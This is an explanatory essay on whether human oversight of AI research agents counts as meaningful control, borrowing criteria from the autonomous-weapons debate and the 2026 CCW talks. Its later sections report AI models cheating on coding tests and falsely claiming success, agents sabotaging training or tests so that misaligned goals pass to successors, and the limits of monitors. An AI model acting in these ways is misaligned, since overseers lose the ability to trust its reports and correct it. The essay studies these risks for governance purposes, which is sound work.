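# Meaningful human control criteria applied to oversight of automated AI research

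## What automated AI research is and why its oversight needs a standard

Automated AI research is AI research and development in which AI systems do a large share of the work. These systems, called AI research agents, propose experiments, write and run the code, analyse the output and write up their findings, with little step-by-step direction from a person. The people whose job is to supervise them, called overseers, can at least formally approve, correct or stop their work. How good that supervision must be before it amounts to control is an open question, and it already matters in practice because the companies that build AI use agents to build the next generation of it.

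An agent is a large language model running in a loop. The model receives a goal in ordinary language and produces a command, such as one to open a file or start a training job. Software carries out the command and feeds the output back to the model, which produces the next command, and so on for minutes or days. An agent can also start other agents and give each part of the job, and one researcher may run several of these loops at once.

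### One project from question to adoption

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sorts the work of the company's agents into six phases, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing the study, building the code and datasets, running the training or the test, analysing the outcome, and communicating it. A further step, adoption, matters at least as much for oversight. In adoption, other people or agents take the finding as settled and build on it. Propagation is the resulting spread of the finding into further experiments, code, training runs or decisions that rely on it.

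Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents carried out most of these steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the project in April 2026. It was alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. People chose the research question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rule. The rule had a floor *f*, the weak supervisor's own score, and a ceiling *c*, the strong model's score after training on correct answers. A method that scores *s* recovers (*s* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*) of the gap between them. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that scored 70 would recover half.

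From there the agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment, ran the tests, passed their findings to other agents working in parallel, and tried again. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute (processing time on specialised chips), or about $22 an hour.

At the adoption stage, the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic puts into production, as Anthropic openly acknowledges. This does not make the 97% score wrong, but a team that adopted the method because of that score would have got less than it expected, and could have learned this only by testing the method again elsewhere. The agents had also been reading and using one another's findings throughout, so some propagation took place before any person had a finished result to review.

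### How far the automation has gone

Anthropic had already published some figures on its own use of agents when it released a new set of metrics on 17 September 2026, as reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people and monitoring systems oversee the agents, and where the compute goes. The share of work that Claude "leads" drew the most attention. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, when about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time.

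"Leads" is one rank on a scale of automation from 0 to 5, as explained in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. At this rank, agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct the course and approve the output. One rank lower, at "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of the work under close human direction. More than 90% of Anthropic's work is at that rank or above. *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, a Chinese account of the same release by 杨, reports that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any of the work Anthropic measured. In about a quarter of the work, then, people now mostly make a request and approve the result, so not much else in their role can make up for poor approval.

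OpenAI's numbers instead measure how often agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, without human intervention, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise can't be attributed to greater ability alone. About two in three attempts at the four-to-eight-hour tasks still failed or needed a person to step in, and someone has to identify those attempts.

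Some of the checking is automated too. For its earlier figures, from January to July, OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine whether a session had succeeded, and Anthropic used a Claude model to evaluate the sessions of other Claude models. There may be no other practical way to grade this much work, but it means that some of the evidence about how well agents perform comes from systems much like the ones being assessed.

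People have mostly kept the choice of research direction for themselves. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and high-level planning made up a minimal part of what its agents wrote. Anthropic likewise finds large but shrinking gaps in its models' judgement about which goals to choose. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's choice with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 64% of the time. Anthropic picked these moments because the human choice had room for improvement, so the results are more useful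 for measuring change from one model to the next than for comparing models with researchers.

It is harder to establish whether all this makes AI itself improve faster. The most thorough outside attempt is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can do little to narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. More generally, *When AI Builds AI*, from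 the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes public knowledge of the subject as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### Approval without criteria

AI agents produce far more activity than people can read. Pistillo and colleagues calculated that on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, people read about one transcript in every one to two million. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, or one or two in every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million. People read about 50 a week. Even at the lower total, reading every transcript at one a minute would take about 20,000 people working forty hours a week. These numbers cover only safety review by dedicated staff. Researchers who set agents to work usually look at what the agents produce, but nobody has published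 a comparable count of how much of it they read or how carefully.

The people who do check the agents' work slow it down. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Suppose a session takes ten hours, eight of them waiting. Making the agent twice as fast saves one hour, while removing the wait saves eight and makes the session five times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, since some of the idle time is probably nights and lunch breaks, but a company in a race would still rather cut the waiting than speed up the agent. Pistillo and colleagues expect the volume and speed of output to push reviewers either to rubber-stamp the agents' work or to hand the reviewing to more agents.

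Rubber-stamping makes automated AI research hard to regulate, because a rubber stamp is still an approval. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of leading scientists from several countries, proposed a red line against AI systems improving themselves or one another without "explicit human approval and assistance". The companies use similar language. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, holds that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design and develop their own successors. Neither phrase specifies what an overseer should do when dozens of results are waiting for review.

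Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) noticed this gap early. Their paper, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, cites the red line but notes that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". Drawing on a two-day workshop with 20 experts, they propose four safeguards. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, detect agents that misuse compute, tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks, and protect their software from theft. The first safeguard comes closest to a criterion for approval because it asks developers to fully understand how their models come about, not merely to know the facts. But it applies to a company as a whole and doesn't specify what would make one person's approval of one result meaningful.

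They wanted the first two safeguards in place by the time agents "automate most internal research and engineering", which they defined as the point when losing its agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. OpenAI has since asked its researchers a similar hypothetical question in a survey, and EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. Survey answers about one's own team are weak evidence, and the question does not match the test exactly. Taken at face value, the result puts OpenAI a little short of the threshold in late 2026, while the criteria for approval are still missing.

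The debate on autonomous weapons ran into a similar difficulty. States, campaigners and philosophers responded with the idea of meaningful human control, which requires human control to meet stated conditions beyond a person's presence in the process. The conditions they proposed were roughly that the person knows enough, has time to think, can intervene and can answer for the outcome. They proposed them for attacks rather than experiments, but these conditions are an obvious place to look for the missing criteria.

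### The leaked evaluation

A hypothetical case shows what the criteria would have to detect. A company wants its next model to give fewer deceptive answers. A researcher, who is also the overseer, asks a group of AI agents to find a way to do this. The agents propose a change to the training method, write the code, train a model with it, and test the model on 1,000 questions designed to elicit deceptive answers. The new model gives 42 deceptive answers, compared with 180 from a model trained the old way. The agents write a two-page summary with the numbers and a plausible explanation of why the method works. The overseer reads it, finds nothing odd, and approves the result after twenty minutes.

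By the next morning, a second group of agents has added the method to the company's standard training recipe. A third group is using a model trained with it to grade the honesty of other models. A fourth has switched off an older, slower honesty check, reasoning that the new method makes it redundant.

The result is false, and the method does not reduce deception. One of the agents took training data from a shared store of examples that included 800 of the 1,000 test questions with their correct answers, and the model learned those answers. It gave 8 deceptive answers on those 800 questions. On the 200 it had never seen, it gave 34 (17%), compared with the 36 expected at the old rate of 18%. Chance alone could move that count by about five in either direction, so a difference of two is not evidence of an improvement.

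No agent lied in this example. The counts in the summary were correct, and the agent that assembled the training data spoiled a test by accident. Clymer and colleagues worry about a worse case, in which agents with their own goals falsify a safety experiment to mislead the researchers. In that case, the overseer would have had the same two pages to judge from.

The approval was also explicit, and a person had assisted by setting the question, so the case arguably does not cross the 2024 red line. The overseer did not have a comparison of the test questions with the training data. A short script can make that comparison in minutes if the questions have leaked word for word, but a requirement of human approval alone gives nobody a reason to ask for the comparison.

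## The conditions proposed for human control of weapons

Article 36, a British campaign group named after a rule of international law that requires states to review new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the weapons debate in 2013. A government can truthfully say that people control almost any weapon, because somebody built it, switched it on and sent it somewhere. The group added "meaningful" to exclude such empty forms of control, including an operator pressing a button whenever a computer prompts them to.

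In the same year, the subject reached the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the member states asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) then took over. By then, several people had tried to spell out what "meaningful" required.

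### Five lists

Article 36 proposed three conditions. First, operators and planners need information about the target area, the reasons for choosing a target, the aim of the mission and the likely effects. Second, a person must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for it. The overseer in the leaked evaluation explicitly approved the result, and so would meet the second condition but not the first.

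The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics, set a stricter minimum in 2014. The commander must have full awareness of the situation in the target area and be able to react to any changes since the attack was planned. The commander must also think actively about the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and who else might get hurt. There must also be a quick way to suspend or abort the attack.

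Many ordinary weapons fail that test. An artillery crew often cannot see where its shell will land, and nobody can stop the shell once it is fired. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, raised this kind of objection in 2015 and based their own criteria on how soldiers already use weapons. They require operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. Engineers must also have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces must have trained its operators, well enough for control to be effective. The criteria do not include an abort switch or a minimum time for thought, and part of the control they describe comes from testing and training done long before any attack.

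In 2016, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes proposed that the technology itself should be predictable, reliable and transparent. They also proposed that the user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. People should act, and be able to intervene, in good time, and someone should be accountable to a definite standard.

The fifth list came in 2020 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. It consists of practical limits on the weapon, on the environment in which it operates, and on how people and the machine interact. Suppose a ship launches a weapon that can attack only radar transmitters, for one hour, over a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic. The crew may not know which transmitter it will hit, but they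 can rule out many other targets. Supervision and a way to switch the weapon off add further protection.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave meaningful human control a philosophical basis in 2018. Their first condition, tracking, is that a system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Their second, tracing, is that its outcomes lead back to a person who understood both the system and their own responsibility for it. A well-designed system could meet both conditions while running without an operator, and close supervision does not ensure that a system meets either.

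### Four conditions on the person and one on the machine

In outline, the five practical lists compare as follows.

| List | Knowledge | Time to think | Ability to intervene | Responsibility | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Target area, reasons for the target, aim, effects | No item | A person must start the attack | Planners and operators are accountable | No item |
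| Committee for Robot Arms Control (2014) | Full awareness, including late changes | Active thought and enough time | Quick means to suspend or abort | No item | No item |
| Horowitz and Scharre (2015) | Enough to judge whether the attack is lawful | A conscious decision, but no set time | No item | No item | In part, through design and testing |
| Roff and Moyes (2016) | Accurate information on outcome, technology and context | Action in good time | Intervention in good time | Accountability to a definite standard | Predictable, reliable, transparent technology |
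| SIPRI and ICRC (2020) | Effects that users can foresee because of the limits | No item | Supervision and a way to step in | No item | Limits on targets, area, duration and surroundings |

These lists do not show one agreed standard, despite a decade of argument. Knowledge is the only condition that appears in every row. Only the Committee for Robot Arms Control explicitly asks for enough time to deliberate. Responsibility appears in two lists, but they are not independent, since Moyes helped to run Article 36.

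The combined lists, reworded for overseers of AI research, set four conditions for the person in charge. The knowledge condition requires the overseer to understand the system, the situation and the likely effects well enough to judge. The deliberation condition requires enough time to think before a decision takes effect. The intervention condition requires the overseer to be able to stop or change the outcome before it does harm. The responsibility condition requires that an outcome be traceable to people who can rightly answer for it. Some of the lists also require the machine to be predictable, because otherwise even a well-informed person with plenty of time has little to reason from.

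In war, attackers need knowledge mainly to comply with the law. International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, requires them to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. They cannot do this without some idea of what the weapon will hit. Predictability also helps them comply, and it improves safety, because a weapon that behaves unexpectedly endangers the side using it too.

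Deliberation also helps with legality, but many of its advocates defend it on grounds of dignity too. They hold that a decision to kill someone, even a lawful target, wrongs that person if no human has actually thought about it. Intervention is mainly for safety, since plans go wrong and circumstances change after launch.

Responsibility secures accountability, which the lists and the campaigners connect with control in different ways. Article 36 made accountability one of the components of control. Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition against autonomous weapons, argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control. Panama's delegate told the experts in September 2026 that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. If the coalition and the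 delegate are right, naming a responsible person does not create control and may only supply someone to blame.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States chose its own wording before the campaign's phrase appeared. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

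The government explained "appropriate" in a white paper of August 2018. It argued that no single level of judgment suits every case, because the right level may differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare, and even between the functions of one weapon. By this reasoning, a fixed standard would be too strict for a system that shoots down incoming missiles or too lax for one that searches for vehicles in a town.

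"Judgment" also differs from "control". The department requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, but it does not require anyone to steer the weapon by hand. A commander who understands a weapon's limits and sends it out on that basis has exercised judgment in this sense, even if nobody watches what follows.

The directive therefore does not ban weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, which it describes as having the human "out of the loop". It distinguishes them from weapons whose operators can monitor and halt an attack ("on the loop") and from those that engage only targets or target groups a person has selected ("in the loop"). Senior officials must approve the autonomous weapons that the directive covers before formal development and again before they enter service. The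 deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

Much of the detail agrees with the five lists. Operators must have training to understand what the system can and cannot do, and an interface they can easily read. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or request more input from the operator. If the system's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again.

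The American position has a knowledge condition, a partial intervention condition and extensive provisions on predictability. It sets no minimum time to deliberate, and the department that wants the weapon also decides which level of judgment is appropriate. "Meaningful" and "appropriate" differ most on who decides whether control is adequate. Outsiders can more easily object that control is not meaningful, since "appropriate" leaves more to the people already in charge. Critics call both words vague, with some justification.

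The retesting rule would be demanding if a company applied it to AI research, where many experiments are meant to produce a changed system. The directive does not cover such research. It exempts even the military's own autonomous cyber capabilities, as well as unarmed platforms.

### The wording in the UN talks

The ICRC was still using the campaigners' phrase three days before the CCW's Review Conference ended in November 2026, when its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". The states had replaced the phrase in their own drafts. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), has "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By July 2026 the requirement was for "human judgement and control", and in September it became "control and human judgment". The UN disarmament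 office's list of meetings (UNODA, 2026) includes a side event that week whose title ended with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records the delegates' reasons for swapping two nouns. Israel's delegate objected that reading "human judgment and control" as a single concept suggests that a person controls the weapon throughout its operation. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment through the system's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon needs. A person makes the judgments the law calls for, and measures of control, some built into the machine, give effect to those judgments.

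The new order thus connects "human" and "control" less closely. Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one because the text later made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh wanted to be sure that the draft's phrase "directly or indirectly" would not allow human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural".

Singapore objected to the intervention condition. One proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of the weapon. Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to imply constant human control, which contradicts the notion of autonomy, and gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully in that time. The example shows that rewording the condition can't make people react faster,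 but not that they should give up intervention when there is time for it. It also leaves open how much people must decide beforehand when there isn't time.

The ICRC, by contrast, proposed that people control a weapon's effects. Its delegate told the meeting that the law requires people to be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. A crew that could not stop a missile might still meet this requirement if it had limited the missile's targets and area tightly enough.

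There was disagreement over which limits should be compulsory. The ICRC insisted that all the measures in the draft should apply to every autonomous weapon, though their details may vary. It pointed out that the measures were already undemanding because they set no maximum area or number of hours. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations and wanted states to choose among them according to circumstances. Bangladesh worried that expressions such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional.

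Earlier drafts restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, but this limit had been removed. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored. It gave the example of a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers and then go back to carrying civilians. A weapon that attacks the bus on old information may kill the wrong people, whereas a warship remains a military object. The limit therefore reduces how much anyone has to know at the moment of the strike. The ICRC also regretted that the draft did not ban weapons that target people directly.

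Requirements for predictability varied between drafts. *CCW Report Vol 14 No 1*, a disarmament newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, reports that some participants in the consultations of early 2026 complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. The July draft contained such terms. According to the ICRC's paper, it prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it required weapons to function in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way. The ICRC called the requirements for testing and predictability "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". Stop Killer Robots likewise treats an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects as a key component of meaningful human control, and says this understanding depends on the same four properties.

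On 3 September, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a further revision. According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, he explained a small amendment to the paragraph on understanding. Because an understanding "is difficult to ensure", the text would instead ensure that the matter "can be understood". This weakens the knowledge condition considerably, since the overseer who approved the leaked evaluation could have understood it but did not.

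The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. In den Bosch later summarised it for the states preparing the Review Conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and it specifies how people are to exercise them and through which measures. It also requires that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", and it includes measures on responsibility and accountability. Three of the four conditions therefore have some counterpart in the text, but the chair's summary does not mention the fourth, deliberation.

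States gave their own interpretations even before the adoption. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and it placed this understanding on the United Nations record. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves.

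Others thought the text had lost too much. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and to keep its paragraph on the human role. Austria regretted the deletion of important paragraphs and the last-minute changes by a few delegations. Morales (2026) wrote in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* that the UN had defined autonomous weapons while weakening control over them. The Korean weekly 한겨레21 also reported, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), that phrases on human control had been removed.

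The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari notes that the components need only operate together. In a network, the sensors, computers and weapons involved may differ from one attack to the next, so what counts as the system changes with the circumstances and may be impossible to determine in advance. This complicates the knowledge condition, because a person can hardly be expected to understand a system without knowing what belongs to it. Groups of AI research agents that start other agents raise the same difficulty.

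### The outcome of November 2026

The Review Conference ended in Geneva on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so a few of its 128 member states can block a decision. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, said that around 100 countries favoured legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

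The states agreed on a two-year mandate. The Group of Governmental Experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons, according to the legal news service Jurist, and states will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology, while most participating governments replied that this law was not designed for automated targeting decisions. The Swiss presidency called the compromise a "significant step forward", and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

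Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not resolve the outstanding issues. Two more years of talks may still produce clearer language on human control, but a non-binding text that let each state choose the forms and methods of that control, as Russia wants, would leave every government to assess its own compliance. AI companies that write their own rules for overseeing research agents already judge their own compliance in much the same way.

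## How a research finding differs from an attack as an object of control

The conditions for meaningful human control were written with attacks in mind. Under the law of war, an attack is an act of violence against the enemy. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) sets out the duties of those who carry one out, most of which are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means that limit harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong.

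In research, the closest equivalent to an attack as an object of control is a finding, which is a claim, such as "this training method reduces deception", together with the evidence for it. A finding differs from an attack in at least ten ways, some of which make human control easier and others harder.

| Feature | Attack | Research finding | Effect on the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Commanders can in principle judge each one | One of thousands | Knowledge: overseers must choose what to examine |
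| Victim | People at a known place | Nobody, until someone uses the finding | Knowledge: later uses matter more than present surroundings |
| Reversal | Usually impossible | Possible in principle | Intervention: can often come after approval |
| Urgency | An enemy may be acting | Competitors at most | Deliberation: easier to demand |
| Law | Article 57 and related rules | No comparable rules | Responsibility: no outside standard |
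| Checking | Nobody can run it again | Replication and machine-checking | Knowledge: checks can partly replace it |
| Signs of error | Visible damage | Often none | Intervention: no signal to act on |
| Expertise | Commander knows more than the weapon's software | Agent may know more than the overseer | Knowledge: harder to meet |
| Later systems | Little effect | May shape the agent's successors | All four: stricter |
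| Overseer's tools | The weapon did not make them | Agents may have made them | Knowledge: less reliable |

### What counts as one decision

The campaign group Article 36 (2016) based its case for human control on the individual attack. One attack may include several strikes on several objects, but it needs limits in space and time. A commander who judged only the operation as a whole could approve it for its broad effects even if it contained many unlawful strikes. The group feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the meaning of "an attack" to cover whole operations, and it wanted a fresh human judgement before a machine moved from one attack to the next.

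A single finding is harder to define than a single attack, and nobody has agreed on a definition. An overseer can approve one measurement, a paper, or a line of research with hundreds of experiments. With 30,000 agents at work, nobody can approve every measurement, and an overseer who approves a whole line of research learns almost nothing about any one measurement in it.

A more workable unit is the decision to use a finding. In the leaked evaluation, a single approval led to three uses with quite different stakes: a changed training recipe, a new honesty grader and the removal of an old check. If removing the check had needed its own approval, someone would at least have had a reason to ask what would catch an error without it.

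### Where the conditions can relax

A commander has to know who is near the target because the attack may kill them within minutes. A research finding causes no harm until someone relies on it, and the same finding may be harmless in a blog post but dangerous in a training recipe. The overseer therefore needs to know where the finding will be used, which is hard when agents pick up one another's results without asking.

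Researchers can also withdraw a false finding. This weakens the case for full understanding before every approval, because an organisation that can reliably undo its mistakes can risk approving some things quickly. It may not be able to undo them once other work depends on the finding, but that is a separate problem.

Attacks can also require faster decisions than research findings do. Quéguiner describes targets that appear suddenly and leave very little time to strike, so armed forces use a faster analysis with criteria fixed in advance. He cites claims from the 2003 war in Iraq that estimates of civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets, but not for emerging ones. Delay may put an AI company behind its rivals, but a training method will still be available if the company takes longer to decide, so the military's reason for skipping deliberation mostly doesn't apply.

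A drawback of having no such law for research findings is that "adequate knowledge" lacks the meaning a court could give it when judging an attack. Article 57 does not demand certainty, but bombing on mere suspicion breaks the law, and Quéguiner reads the article as requiring attackers to use the most effective means reasonably available to them and to seek more information when in doubt.

AI research has no rule like the one against bombing on suspicion, so an overseer can approve a result on a hunch without breaking one. The European Union's AI Act covers AI systems and models that companies place on the EU market, and systems whose outputs people use there. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act presupposes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, which makes it a poor fit for agents. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and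 proposed laws mostly don't require companies to disclose how much of their research and decision-making they have handed over to AI.

### Replication and machine-checking in place of judgement

Nobody can repeat an attack to find out whether the building really was a barracks, but researchers can test many findings again. A few findings can be checked more conclusively because they come from what Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. In fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a model's honesty, reasonable experts may disagree.

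For crisp tasks, a machine can do nearly all the checking. Pistillo and colleagues mention OpenAI's machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Around 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Reading them all would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work. Nobody has to, because a program verified the proof. An expert still has to check that the formal statement it verified matches the intended problem, but that takes far less time. An overseer who understands that statement and has good reason to trust the program can know enough without following the proof.

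Repeating an experiment does not always expose its errors. If someone reran the leaked evaluation with the same code and data, the model would again give about 42 deceptive answers, and the result would look confirmed. On 1,000 fresh questions it would give about 170, compared with 180 for a model trained the old way, and chance alone can move such a count by a dozen. The value of a replication therefore depends on what someone chooses to vary.

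Additional replications help less if they share a weakness. Suppose ten teams of agents each test a safety claim, and each has a 30% chance of overlooking a fatal flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten overlook it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, which hides the flaw completely. The chance that all ten overlook it is then about 10%, and adding a hundred more teams that share the assumption would not bring it below 10%.

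Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, without the numbers, of ten papers that all depend on one theory of how AI models behave. Human researchers share assumptions too, but ten copies of a model have the same weights and training data, so they probably share more blind spots than ten human teams do.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect fuzzy tasks to be more common in alignment research than in research on capabilities (what a model can do). A capabilities researcher can usually measure the property that matters, for example with a benchmark. An alignment researcher cannot safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm, so has to use stand-ins such as honesty tests and judge how much they reveal. Replication can confirm a score on such a test, but not whether the test measures honesty. The overseer's own understanding is therefore hardest to replace in alignment research,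 where a mistake may matter most.

### Where research is harder to control

When a missile hits the wrong building, someone usually finds out because the damage is visible, but a false research finding may leave no visible sign. Even a perfect stop button doesn't help an overseer who never sees a reason to press it. In many sciences, later work exposes the mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until an experiment in 1887 and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on such corrections, because a company may deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers that its safety assessment was too optimistic.

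Some errors may also be unusually hard to notice. In war, the enemy creates such errors deliberately with decoys, as Yugoslavia did against NATO bombers in 1999. Research agents can produce something similar unintentionally. If developers train them on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones human judges miss. Other errors may be too strange for a reviewer to look for. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model taking the test that it is being tested.

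Much of this argument is a prediction, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many of current models' errors are relatively easy to catch. They do cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Stronger models have since replaced both, so those exact rates are out of date.

The overseer may also know less than the agent. Nobody expects a missile's guidance system to understand the war better than the commander does, but a research agent may have read more of the literature than its overseer, run all the experiments and written all the code. Bowkis and colleagues think some future alignment methods may depend on arguments no human can follow. The overseer can ask for an explanation, but it will come from the agent or another system like it.

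Research agents also help to build their successors, which missiles don't do. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which an agent with the wrong goals interferes with training or sabotages tests, so that its successor has the same goals and more ability. The leaked evaluation is a milder version without sabotage, since the false result changed the recipe for every later model. When a finding affects how a company trains or tests its models, approving it also affects how well people can control later models, which justifies a higher standard for all four conditions.

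Agents also supply many of the overseer's instruments. According to Pistillo and colleagues, they generate test data, summarise and filter evaluation findings, and monitor other agents, whose blind spots they may share. Military commanders sometimes have bad instruments too, but the weapons they oversee do not produce those instruments.

### A release decision and a target list

Some of the most important decisions about both attacks and findings do not fit the contrast drawn so far between quick, final attacks and slow, correctable findings.

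Suppose a company relies on honesty tests to decide whether to let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once people have copies, the company can't get them back. Pistillo and colleagues list releases among the decisions where a wrong approval could do serious damage or be difficult to undo, along with starting costly training runs and reducing oversight of agents. Such a release has most of the features of an attack, including urgency if a rival is about to launch, and lacks only an identifiable victim.

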